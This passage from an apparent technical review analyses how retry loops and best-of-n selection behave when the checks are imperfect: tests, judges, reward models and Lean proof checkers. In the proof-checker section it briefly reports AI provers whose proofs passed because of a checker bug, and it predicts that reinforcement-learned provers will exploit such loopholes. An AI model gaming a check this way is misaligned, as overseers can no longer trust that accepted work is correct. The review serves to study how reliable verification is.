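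The formula for best-of-n follows from counting the ways to lose. A given draw is wrong with probability 1 − p. Its score corresponds to some false-accept rate f, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, and each of them does so with probability

ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − τ(f))

Any of the n draws could be the wrong winner, so

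accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(n − 1) df

With a perfect check, τ is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, the probability that at least one draw is correct.

Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-n with rejection sampling, their name for independent retries that continue until a score reaches a chosen threshold. At any one threshold, the earlier result still holds and precision is the same on every attempt. Raising the threshold costs more attempts and moves the operating point towards the bottom left of the curve. There τ/f approaches r, the slope of the curve at its origin, and accuracy approaches

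rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The accuracy of best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. For the earlier generator that is right 10% of the time, a slope of nine again gives a limit of 50%, which more computing power doesn't change. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the slope is infinite or some threshold admits correct outputs and no wrong ones.

Before that limit, rejection sampling does at least as well as keeping the highest-scoring output for the same average number of draws, provided that the ROC curve is concave (it never gets steeper from left to right). Rejection sampling can stop early when the first output scores high enough, which leaves more draws for runs that start badly.

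Concavity also determines when extra draws can reduce accuracy. The slope of the curve at a threshold is the ratio of correct to wrong outputs at that score, with each group scaled to the same size. If this ratio never falls as the score rises, the curve is concave, and Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy then never falls as n grows. Overoptimization on a task where outputs are either right or wrong therefore requires a non-concave curve. The curve in the normal example is non-concave because the ratio peaks near 2.5 and then declines towards zero.

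Many checks have a top score that several outputs can share, such as a test suite that scores programs by the number of tests they pass. Once n is large enough for some programs to pass every test, best-of-n picks at random among them, and further draws barely change its precision. Best-of-n then works like a pass/fail check with a fixed threshold, so the case for Alice applies again.

### Why small trials do not predict large ones

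The accuracy of best-of-2 depends on p and the total area under the ROC curve. With very large n, accuracy depends on one corner of the curve, which makes up a negligible part of that area. Dorner and colleagues use this to prove that accuracy at the values of n already tried cannot reliably predict accuracy at much larger n. For any check whose accuracy tends to a limit below 100%, and any number of draws already tried, there is a second check that performs almost identically up to that number but then tends to 0%, and a third that does the same but tends to 100%.

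Suppose that one output in a million gets the highest possible score. In trials of up to a thousand draws, such an output appears at most 0.1% of the time, so it hardly affects measured accuracy. With a hundred million draws, one is almost certain to appear and be kept. Accuracy then approaches 100% if outputs of this type are correct, and 0% if they exploit a gap in the check. If the curve of accuracy against the number of draws is known to be concave, accuracy can't eventually fall, but how far it will rise is still unknown.

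Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with open Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the scores were averaged. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each of a small set of questions, estimated the ROC curves and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions closely matched the simulated results. Because the same answers were used for both the curves and the simulations, this match confirms the formulas but does not show that the curves can be estimated from a few samples. On one question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the results with different judges were almost identical up to three draws and then diverged.

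The theorems cover one task at a time, so the team also ran both methods on all of GSM8K and on MATH500, a smaller set of harder problems. Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged them. Rejection sampling, limited to 25 attempts per question, did better at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two judges performed equally well with few draws, and the larger judge was clearly better only with more.

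### Heavy-tailed errors

When quality varies by degree, the tail of the error distribution also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true quality plus an independent error and examines how the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Increasing n in best-of-n selection similarly favors higher scores.

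Whether the highest-scoring outputs are also good depends on how quickly extreme scoring errors become rare. Normally distributed errors have light tails, so an extreme score is much more likely to come from a fairly large error combined with high quality than from one huge error. If quality has no upper limit, its average among the selected outputs then grows without limit as selection gets stronger. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law, an extreme score most likely comes from a single enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality, average quality falls back to that of an unselected output as selection gets stronger, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

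Light-tailed errors are safe only if they are independent of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is standard normal. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and no error has a heavy tail. Yet as the score cutoff rises, average quality among the outputs above it tends to 0, the generator's overall average, because only outputs of middling quality can have inflated scores.

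Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One gave roughly normal scores to 30,000 random token sequences. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, though its scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but sampling provides little evidence about extremes that occur once in a billion outputs. Light-tailed errors also wouldn't explain why researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are not independent in practice. If so, the counterexample is a better guide to real reward models than the theorem about heavy tails.

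### When best-of-n is close to optimal

These results show that best-of-n can fail, but not that another way of using the same samples and scores would do better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) examines whether another method would, using win rate, the probability that the returned output is better than a random one from the same generator. It measures the reward model's error, ε, by how often the model misranks two random outputs, with partial penalties for ties.

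They compare best-of-n with an ideal selector and bound its regret, the difference between the two win rates. One part of the bound falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain outputs as good as the ideal selector's. The other part grows in proportion to n, because best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw, and so can raise the reward model's error rate from ε to at most nε. If the model misranks one random pair in a thousand, ten draws can raise the error rate to at most 1%, but with a thousand draws the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Iyengar's limit on the damage from false acceptances has the same form.

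Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method that can only sample outputs and read their scores. With the best choice of n, best-of-n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured average true reward, which a few very valuable outputs can dominate. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the measures used in the two analyses agree, and best-of-n is close to optimal under both.

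This optimality is a worst-case guarantee that depends on choosing n well. The best n depends on the reward model's error and on how rare good outputs are, and an operator usually knows neither. The results of Dorner and colleagues also mean that an operator cannot find the best n from trials with few draws.

One way to avoid this decline is to keep the score cut-off from rising as n grows. Sriraman and Block analyse a variant that draws n outputs and returns a random one from the top 1/M, where M stays fixed. Its guarantee does not get worse with more draws, because the extra samples only locate the cut-off more accurately. Since the cut-off is fixed, the selection pressure settles at log M. Early stopping and pessimistic scoring also limit the pressure. The operator still has to choose M, and if M is too large, the cut-off will fall among the same inflated scores that best-of-n would have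 reached.

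## How often automated checks accept wrong work

The formulas so far take a check's error rates as given. To measure them, researchers need a more reliable verdict on the same outputs, from extra tests, expert reviewers or a known answer. Many studies recheck only the outputs that the check accepted, which gives the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. That figure can differ greatly from the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. Calculating the false-accept rate also requires a count of the wrong outputs that the check rejected.

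### Unit tests for short programs

HumanEval's 164 tasks originally had an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus that raised the average to 764. For each task, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and asked it for difficult inputs, getting about 30. The tool then made about a thousand more by randomly altering these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A program fails if its output on any valid input differs from that of the reference solution.

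One task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The program still passed the original tests because the shared elements of the test lists happened to come out in the right order.

The table gives results for five models that each wrote one program per task. The last two columns follow from the pass rates, assuming the extended tests catch every error. If they miss some, the true figures are higher.

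| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Wrong share of accepted programs | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% | 16% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% | 7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 5% | 1% |

Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong was the same for GPT-4 and StarCoder, even though the tests accepted half of GPT-4's wrong programs and only 7% of StarCoder's. GPT-4 wrote far fewer wrong programs, which nearly offset the higher rate at which the tests accepted them. A false-accept rate therefore depends on both the check and the model that generates the outputs, so a developer who switches to a stronger model cannot assume that the old rate still holds.

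Iyengar found the same pattern with many samples per task. Across 17 models, the false-accept rate of the original HumanEval tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it correlated almost perfectly with the models' accuracy. The EvalPlus team later extended MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. According to *DolphCoder* (2024), MBPP had three tests per task and the extension has 35 times as many. Iyengar found the same pattern in ten models on MBPP.

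More tests help only if they exercise the right cases. Liu and colleagues cut their suite to about 16 tests per task, chosen partly because they had caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4's pass rate on this smaller suite was 78.0%, close to the 76.2% on the full suite. HumanEval's original tests had also missed defects in 18 of its reference solutions. One of these, a date validator, rejected 31 December 1999.

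Some test suites accept much less wrong work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that only four (1.85%) were wrong. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is the share of these accepted repairs that were wrong. The tasks came from programming contests, whose organisers write tests to catch incorrect solutions, and each model started from a program that was already nearly correct. In three of the four wrong repairs, the model had rewritten much of the program. The low rate may therefore not apply to code that a model writes from scratch.

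### Tests in real repositories

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from issues reported in open-source Python projects. A model has to write a patch, and the check runs the project's existing tests and the tests developers added when they fixed the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened.

Developers write such tests to confirm their own fix, and a different patch can fail in ways they had no reason to test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a plotting library that mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to x and y data. The developers' test covered only the case where x and y were both missing, and it accepted an incorrect patch. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an example from the web framework Django, where the tests checked the output of a function that escapes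 special characters but never ran another function that depended on it. A patch that fixed the first function but left the second broken could therefore pass.

Several teams have written stronger tests and run them on patches that had already passed. In *UTBoost* (2025), the new tests rejected 92 of 584 such patches (15.7%) from SWE-bench Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) from SWE-bench Lite, another subset. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated tests for code that the patch affected but the old tests never ran. It also wrote plausible incorrect patches and then tests to reject them. Together, these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Each of these percentages is the share of accepted patches that the new tests found to be wrong, so it depends on the new tests being right. Before the main SWE-ABS evaluation,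 its developers found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests.

In a study METR reported in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR concluded that they would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed, even after correcting for inconsistent reviewing.

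For that correction, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. This reduced the average gap between the tests' pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24. The correction assumes that reviewers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a change only had to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met it, but the models' scores were again about half their scores on the tests.

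METR's figure is the share of passing changes that maintainers would have refused. Some of these changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The share that were functionally wrong is therefore lower.

METR also warns that the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human developers usually do, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of producing mergeable code. This caveat matters less for a loop whose only check is the test suite, because that loop also delivers changes that haven't been revised after a review.

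### Tests that reject correct work

Tests written for one fix can also reject other valid fixes. METR's maintainers looked at a small sample of failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. But the issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which had already been screened to remove such tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a much worse result for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly defective. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate them under human supervision, and separately had five software engineers review each one. In the first review, 200 tasks were judged broken, and in the second, 249 were. OpenAI estimates from these counts that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

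The audit counts defective tasks, so it doesn't show how often tests accept wrong work or what share of accepted work is wrong. Some tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, so they rejected working programs. Some prompts omitted requirements or misled the model. Other tasks had tests that covered so little that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

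OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Passing a broken task is poor evidence that a model did what the prompt asked, although a model can pass one legitimately, for instance by guessing an unstated requirement.

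### Matching final answers in mathematics

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, as Rao and colleagues did. Such a check rarely misjudges that answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct answers line by line. The readers marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but ignored slips that didn't affect the result. The paper's "false positive rate" is the number of flawed solutions divided by the number with a correct answer, so it is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

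One problem required the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. A model from the Qwen2.5-Math series calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but its answer of 3 was still correct because both numbers have the same whole-number part. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct responded to a competition problem with seven headed steps describing what a solver would do. It performed none of the calculations, yet gave the correct answer, 245.

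Flawed solutions appeared with every model, benchmark and selection method in the study. They made up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems, which fits the earlier formula for precision. A model's training affected this share more than its size did. On problems from AIME, a demanding school competition, the general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a higher share of flawed solutions than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

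Whether these solutions count as wrong depends on their use. They are enough for someone who needs only the number 245, but not for a student who wants to learn the method or a developer collecting worked examples to train another model. For the student and the developer, answer matching can be a weak check even when it never accepts a wrong number. Wang and colleagues tested only models that predate long reasoning traces, and their human reviewers checked fairly small samples.

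### Models as judges

A language model can judge work that has no test suite or reference answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, the smaller set of MATH problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers (the true-accept rate) and 50.7% of wrong ones (the false-accept rate). Only about 22% of the answers were wrong, so wrong answers made up about 13% of those accepted.

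These judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted wrong answers at the average rate, only about 15% would have. A second judge therefore adds less new information than its accuracy suggests.

A common response is to ask several judges and follow the majority. Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the same probability for a wrong answer. Iyengar proves that, on a given task, k calls lower the precision ceiling compared with one call exactly when

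F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting lowers precision if it raises the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. Compared with a single call, a vote is more likely to reject a wrong answer that most judges reject, and more likely to accept one that most judges accept.

In an example from Iyengar, 40% of a generator's answers are correct. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and a single judge call accepts each of these with probability 0.75. It accepts each of the other wrong answers with probability 0.05. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a vote over very many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every persuasive one. Suppose every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Voting then accepts no more correct answers than a single call does, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, falls from 56% to 50%.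 But if each call instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, a large vote accepts all the correct answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers are also accepted.

With real judges, extra calls did slight harm on one benchmark and helped on another. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised false acceptances by 5.2% and true acceptances by 2.6%. This lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of tasks but left the average ceiling almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra judge calls can therefore be useful, but an operator needs labelled examples from the task at hand to tell whether they are.

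Unlike pass/fail tests, checks that give scores have an acceptance threshold that can be adjusted. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model using 19 reward models, each with a fixed threshold. With 16 of the 19, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's. When he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine, about as many as expected by chance.

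### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers come closest to a false-accept rate of zero. In Lean, a widely used language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the author states a theorem in code and supplies a proof. A core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of the logic, so an argument with a missing step fails even if it is persuasive. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a proof that passes is as trustworthy as the kernel's code, and that independently written checkers can guard against mistakes in that code.

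This confidence comes more from the design than from measurement. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to verify claims about simple games, tested its procedure on 12 deliberately invalid proof certificates, and the procedure rejected all of them. Twelve rejections alone would be compatible with a false-accept rate of up to about 20%. The experiment also included six theorems that were true only because their assumptions could never hold or because they applied to no starting position. Lean can accept such theorems, and only a separate audit of the statements flagged them. No part of the procedure detected errors that the researchers had planted in the rules of the games.

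The kernel certifies the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from what its writer meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, for mistakes of this kind. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a formal certificate that the problem was defective. These are counts of faults, many in overlapping copies of the same benchmark, so they do not give an error rate.

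Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing any number by zero also gives 0. A statement that overlooks this can look right and mean something else. Other statements leave out a condition or part of the question. In 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 from the list of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid for that version, but it didn't answer Erdős's question.

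A faulty statement can also make a problem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems on which two AI provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three and the other solved two. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, an AI agent reviewed three false statements over several rounds without catching the errors. It kept failing to prove them and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The kernel prevented a false acceptance, but the agent used its retries on statements that could not be proved.

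Bugs in the checking software can also cause false acceptances. Before version 4.20.0, a Lean command that searches for applicable theorems could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had passed because of this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

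In 2026 people using AI also found several bugs in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin discovered in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted, although such a program already had simpler ways to do this. A more serious bug followed within a week. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that it worked even against comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

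Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, revealed this second bug. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because it exploited an unrelated bug there. The developers published a kernel fix an hour after receiving a report. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more kernel bugs that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. That month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string.

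Most of these false proofs needed elaborate constructions that a generator is very unlikely to produce by ordinary error. The false-accept rate for the stated theorem therefore stays close to zero when retries are independent and the generator only makes ordinary errors. Training or search that rewards acceptance could change this, and the DeepSeek proofs suggest that it already has on a small scale. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one of two people betting on the matter adds that OpenAI may have found some of the Lean bugs it reported without looking for them.

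### From single attempts to retries

Most of these studies examine one output per task from each model or system. For first attempts, they can give either a false-accept rate or the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, but they do not test what happens when a system retries until an output passes. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples, up to 256, and found that the gap between automatic and human grading persisted. But they mostly chose among the samples with a reward model or a weighted vote, rather than stopping at the first one that passed.

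The false-accept rate for first attempts may not apply to later ones. GPT-4's first programs passed the original HumanEval tests on 145 of the 164 tasks, so a retry loop would have continued only on the other 19. The 51% false-accept rate comes from all of GPT-4's wrong first programs, including 20 that passed the tests and would not have been retried. On the 19 remaining tasks, the tests might keep catching nearly all of GPT-4's mistakes, or they might miss one in a second attempt.

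## Experiments with independent retries

Researchers study what happens after the first attempt by sampling many outputs for each task, using a check to select one, and grading that one by a stricter standard. The earliest of these experiments selected the output with the highest score from a learned model. Later ones used test suites, which is closer to how a coding agent retries until its tests pass.

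### Ranking solutions to school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created the GSM8K dataset and used it to test a learned check. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the fine-tuned model generated 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. Using two 6-billion-parameter models, this method slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

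The team then varied the number of solutions generated per problem, and accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and fell after that. They suggested that a larger search runs a growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The generator received no scores, so it was not optimizing against the verifier, and it drew every solution to a problem from the same distribution. Generating more solutions only raised the score a solution needed to be selected, which is enough to lower accuracy if the scores of wrong solutions have a heavier upper tail than those of correct ones.

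A large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues thought this might mean that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse features of a solution. Such features can separate typical good solutions from typical bad ones and still fail at the extremes. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several high-scoring solutions also improved accuracy. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. A wrong solution with an unusually high score can rank first, but its answer can't win a vote unless other high-scoring solutions share it.

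The decline appears in one curve, for one model size, so it shows that overoptimization can happen with a few hundred independent samples but not how common it is.

### A proxy score against a "gold" score

Measuring overoptimization more precisely requires many quality judgments, and human judgments are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the paper trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. A generator then produced n responses to a prompt, the proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that response.

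As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. A simple curve fitted it well:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and single sampling, and the scale is set so that a single draw has an average score of 0. The coefficient α describes how quickly selection improves quality at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline takes many more draws than the rise. If the peak came at 100 draws, for example, the gain would reach zero only after about 5 million.

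The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the larger generator did not overoptimize sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

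The same proxies also served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator instead of choosing among its outputs. The best fit was then

R = d(α − β log d)

with different coefficients. Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both on the way to its peak and on the way down. This makes KL divergence a poor yardstick for comparing the two methods, since training can change a generator in many ways that have no effect on quality. Plotted against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to achieve the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

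So when a system maximizes a score, choosing among independent samples isn't clearly safer than training on that score. This doesn't refute the story of Alice, because her standard stays fixed. The set-up is also limited in that the gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and it labelled every pair without noise. Human judges are noisier and may disagree with a proxy in other ways, so the shape of the curve is more likely to carry over than the values of α and β.

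### The case for repeated sampling

The strongest evidence in favour of retries comes from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from Llama-3 models on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, they drew 250 attempts per issue from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, each a whole session of exploring and editing the repository.

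Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. However, no Pythia model solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage followed a power law in the number of samples, so a developer can roughly predict how much more samples would raise coverage.

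With an exact check, this coverage equals the share of tasks solved. When Lean checked the proofs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more problems with repeated attempts than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues whose tests passed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Retrying could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

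Without an exact check, drawing more samples did little to improve the final answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it misses a correct one that appears once in a thousand samples. The reward model could in principle have identified such rare correct answers, but it did not.

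Correct solutions can be rare and still contain sound reasoning that a check could recognise. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that had reached the reference answer, and the reasoning was sound in 96. Iyengar also reports a scorer that did much better, which combines the scores of a group of weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer it scored highest was right 86% to 93% of the time, with 4 to 64 samples to choose from. On GPQA, however, the same method reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from accepting answers that a single judge call approved.

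The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is a pass rate that may include wrong patches, because the same tests served as both the check and the measure of success. The stronger tests in *UTBoost* rejected 28.4% of passing patches on this benchmark. If that share applied here, the 56% would fall to about 40%, and the 43% record would fall to about 31%. The share of wrong patches after 250 attempts could be higher than 28.4%, since later acceptances come mainly from harder issues. An operator also would not normally have the benchmark's original tests, because developers wrote many of them while fixing the issues.

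Brown and colleagues themselves found that, for 11.3% of the issues, the test suite could give different verdicts on the same patch. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some patches passed only when the elements happened to come out in the expected order. Retrying makes such a lucky pass more likely. If every patch had a 10% chance of a lucky run, 20 attempts would produce at least one pass 88% of the time. However, Brown and colleagues' overall results hardly changed when they removed the affected issues.

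Some CodeContests tests also rejected correct solutions. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one correct solution, often because the tests accepted only one of several right answers. A generator that keeps retrying will sometimes produce the particular answer the tests expect, so retries can get a correct solution past a faulty check.

Iyengar gives two more results that favour retrying. He ran 80,403 of the CodeContests programs, using each problem's public tests as the check and all of its tests as the measure of correctness. The public tests rarely accepted a wrong program. The share of problems for which his planner submitted a correct program rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as its budget grew from the equivalent of four Llama-3-8B samples to the equivalent of 256. In the other result, a language model judged agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified.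 With only one attempt, requiring the judge's approval cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better, so retries can make a stricter check practical.

### Separating the check from the truth

Stroebl and colleagues looked for wrongly accepted programs using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the EvalPlus team's extended benchmarks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether those programs were correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Command Light, a small Cohere model, generated 1,000 per HumanEval+ task because fewer would have left more tasks without a passing program.

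The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, as estimated for unlimited retries. This relationship was close to linear and held across the Command, Llama 3.1 and GPT families. For several weaker models, even unlimited retries gave a lower estimated accuracy than one unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this, and the relationship was steeper on those tasks alone. If the extended tests also miss some errors, the true share of wrong programs is larger than estimated.

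Stroebl and colleagues then simulated retrying with a penalty for mistakes. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model and ran a loop that stopped at the first program to pass within K tries. The loop scored 1 if that program was correct, lost a fixed amount if it was wrong, and scored 0 if no program passed. For every K up to 200, they averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the programs.

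When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was at most five tries for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues examined from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning that nobody should use the model for these tasks. The simulation had no penalty for computation, so these limits result only from the growing share of wrong programs among those accepted on later tries, which happens because tasks vary in difficulty. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they report that the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten.

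For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of tries. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best limit was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not identify an intuitive reason for the difference. The Code Llama and Command models may have more tasks of middling difficulty, which would keep supplying correct programs after many tries. The limit of "at most five" depends on the penalty assumed for mistakes and on the models tested, so it isn't a general rule for retry loops. Nobody knows the right penalty for a typical deployment, and it must be much higher for security software than for a throwaway script.

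### Mostly ordinary mistakes

To see what retrying had selected, Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen wrong programs, five from each benchmark, that had passed the original tests. Some contained errors of logic, like the function that turned decimals into integers. Others mishandled unusual inputs, such as an empty list. One used a loop that was correct but too slow and ran out of time on the larger inputs in the extended tests. The time limit in those tests was one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever was longer.

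Some of these verdicts are debatable. In one HumanEval task, several programs failed because they raised an error on an empty list, while the reference solution returned an empty list. The task description didn't make clear which was right. Stroebl and colleagues expected such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models equally, but did not test this.

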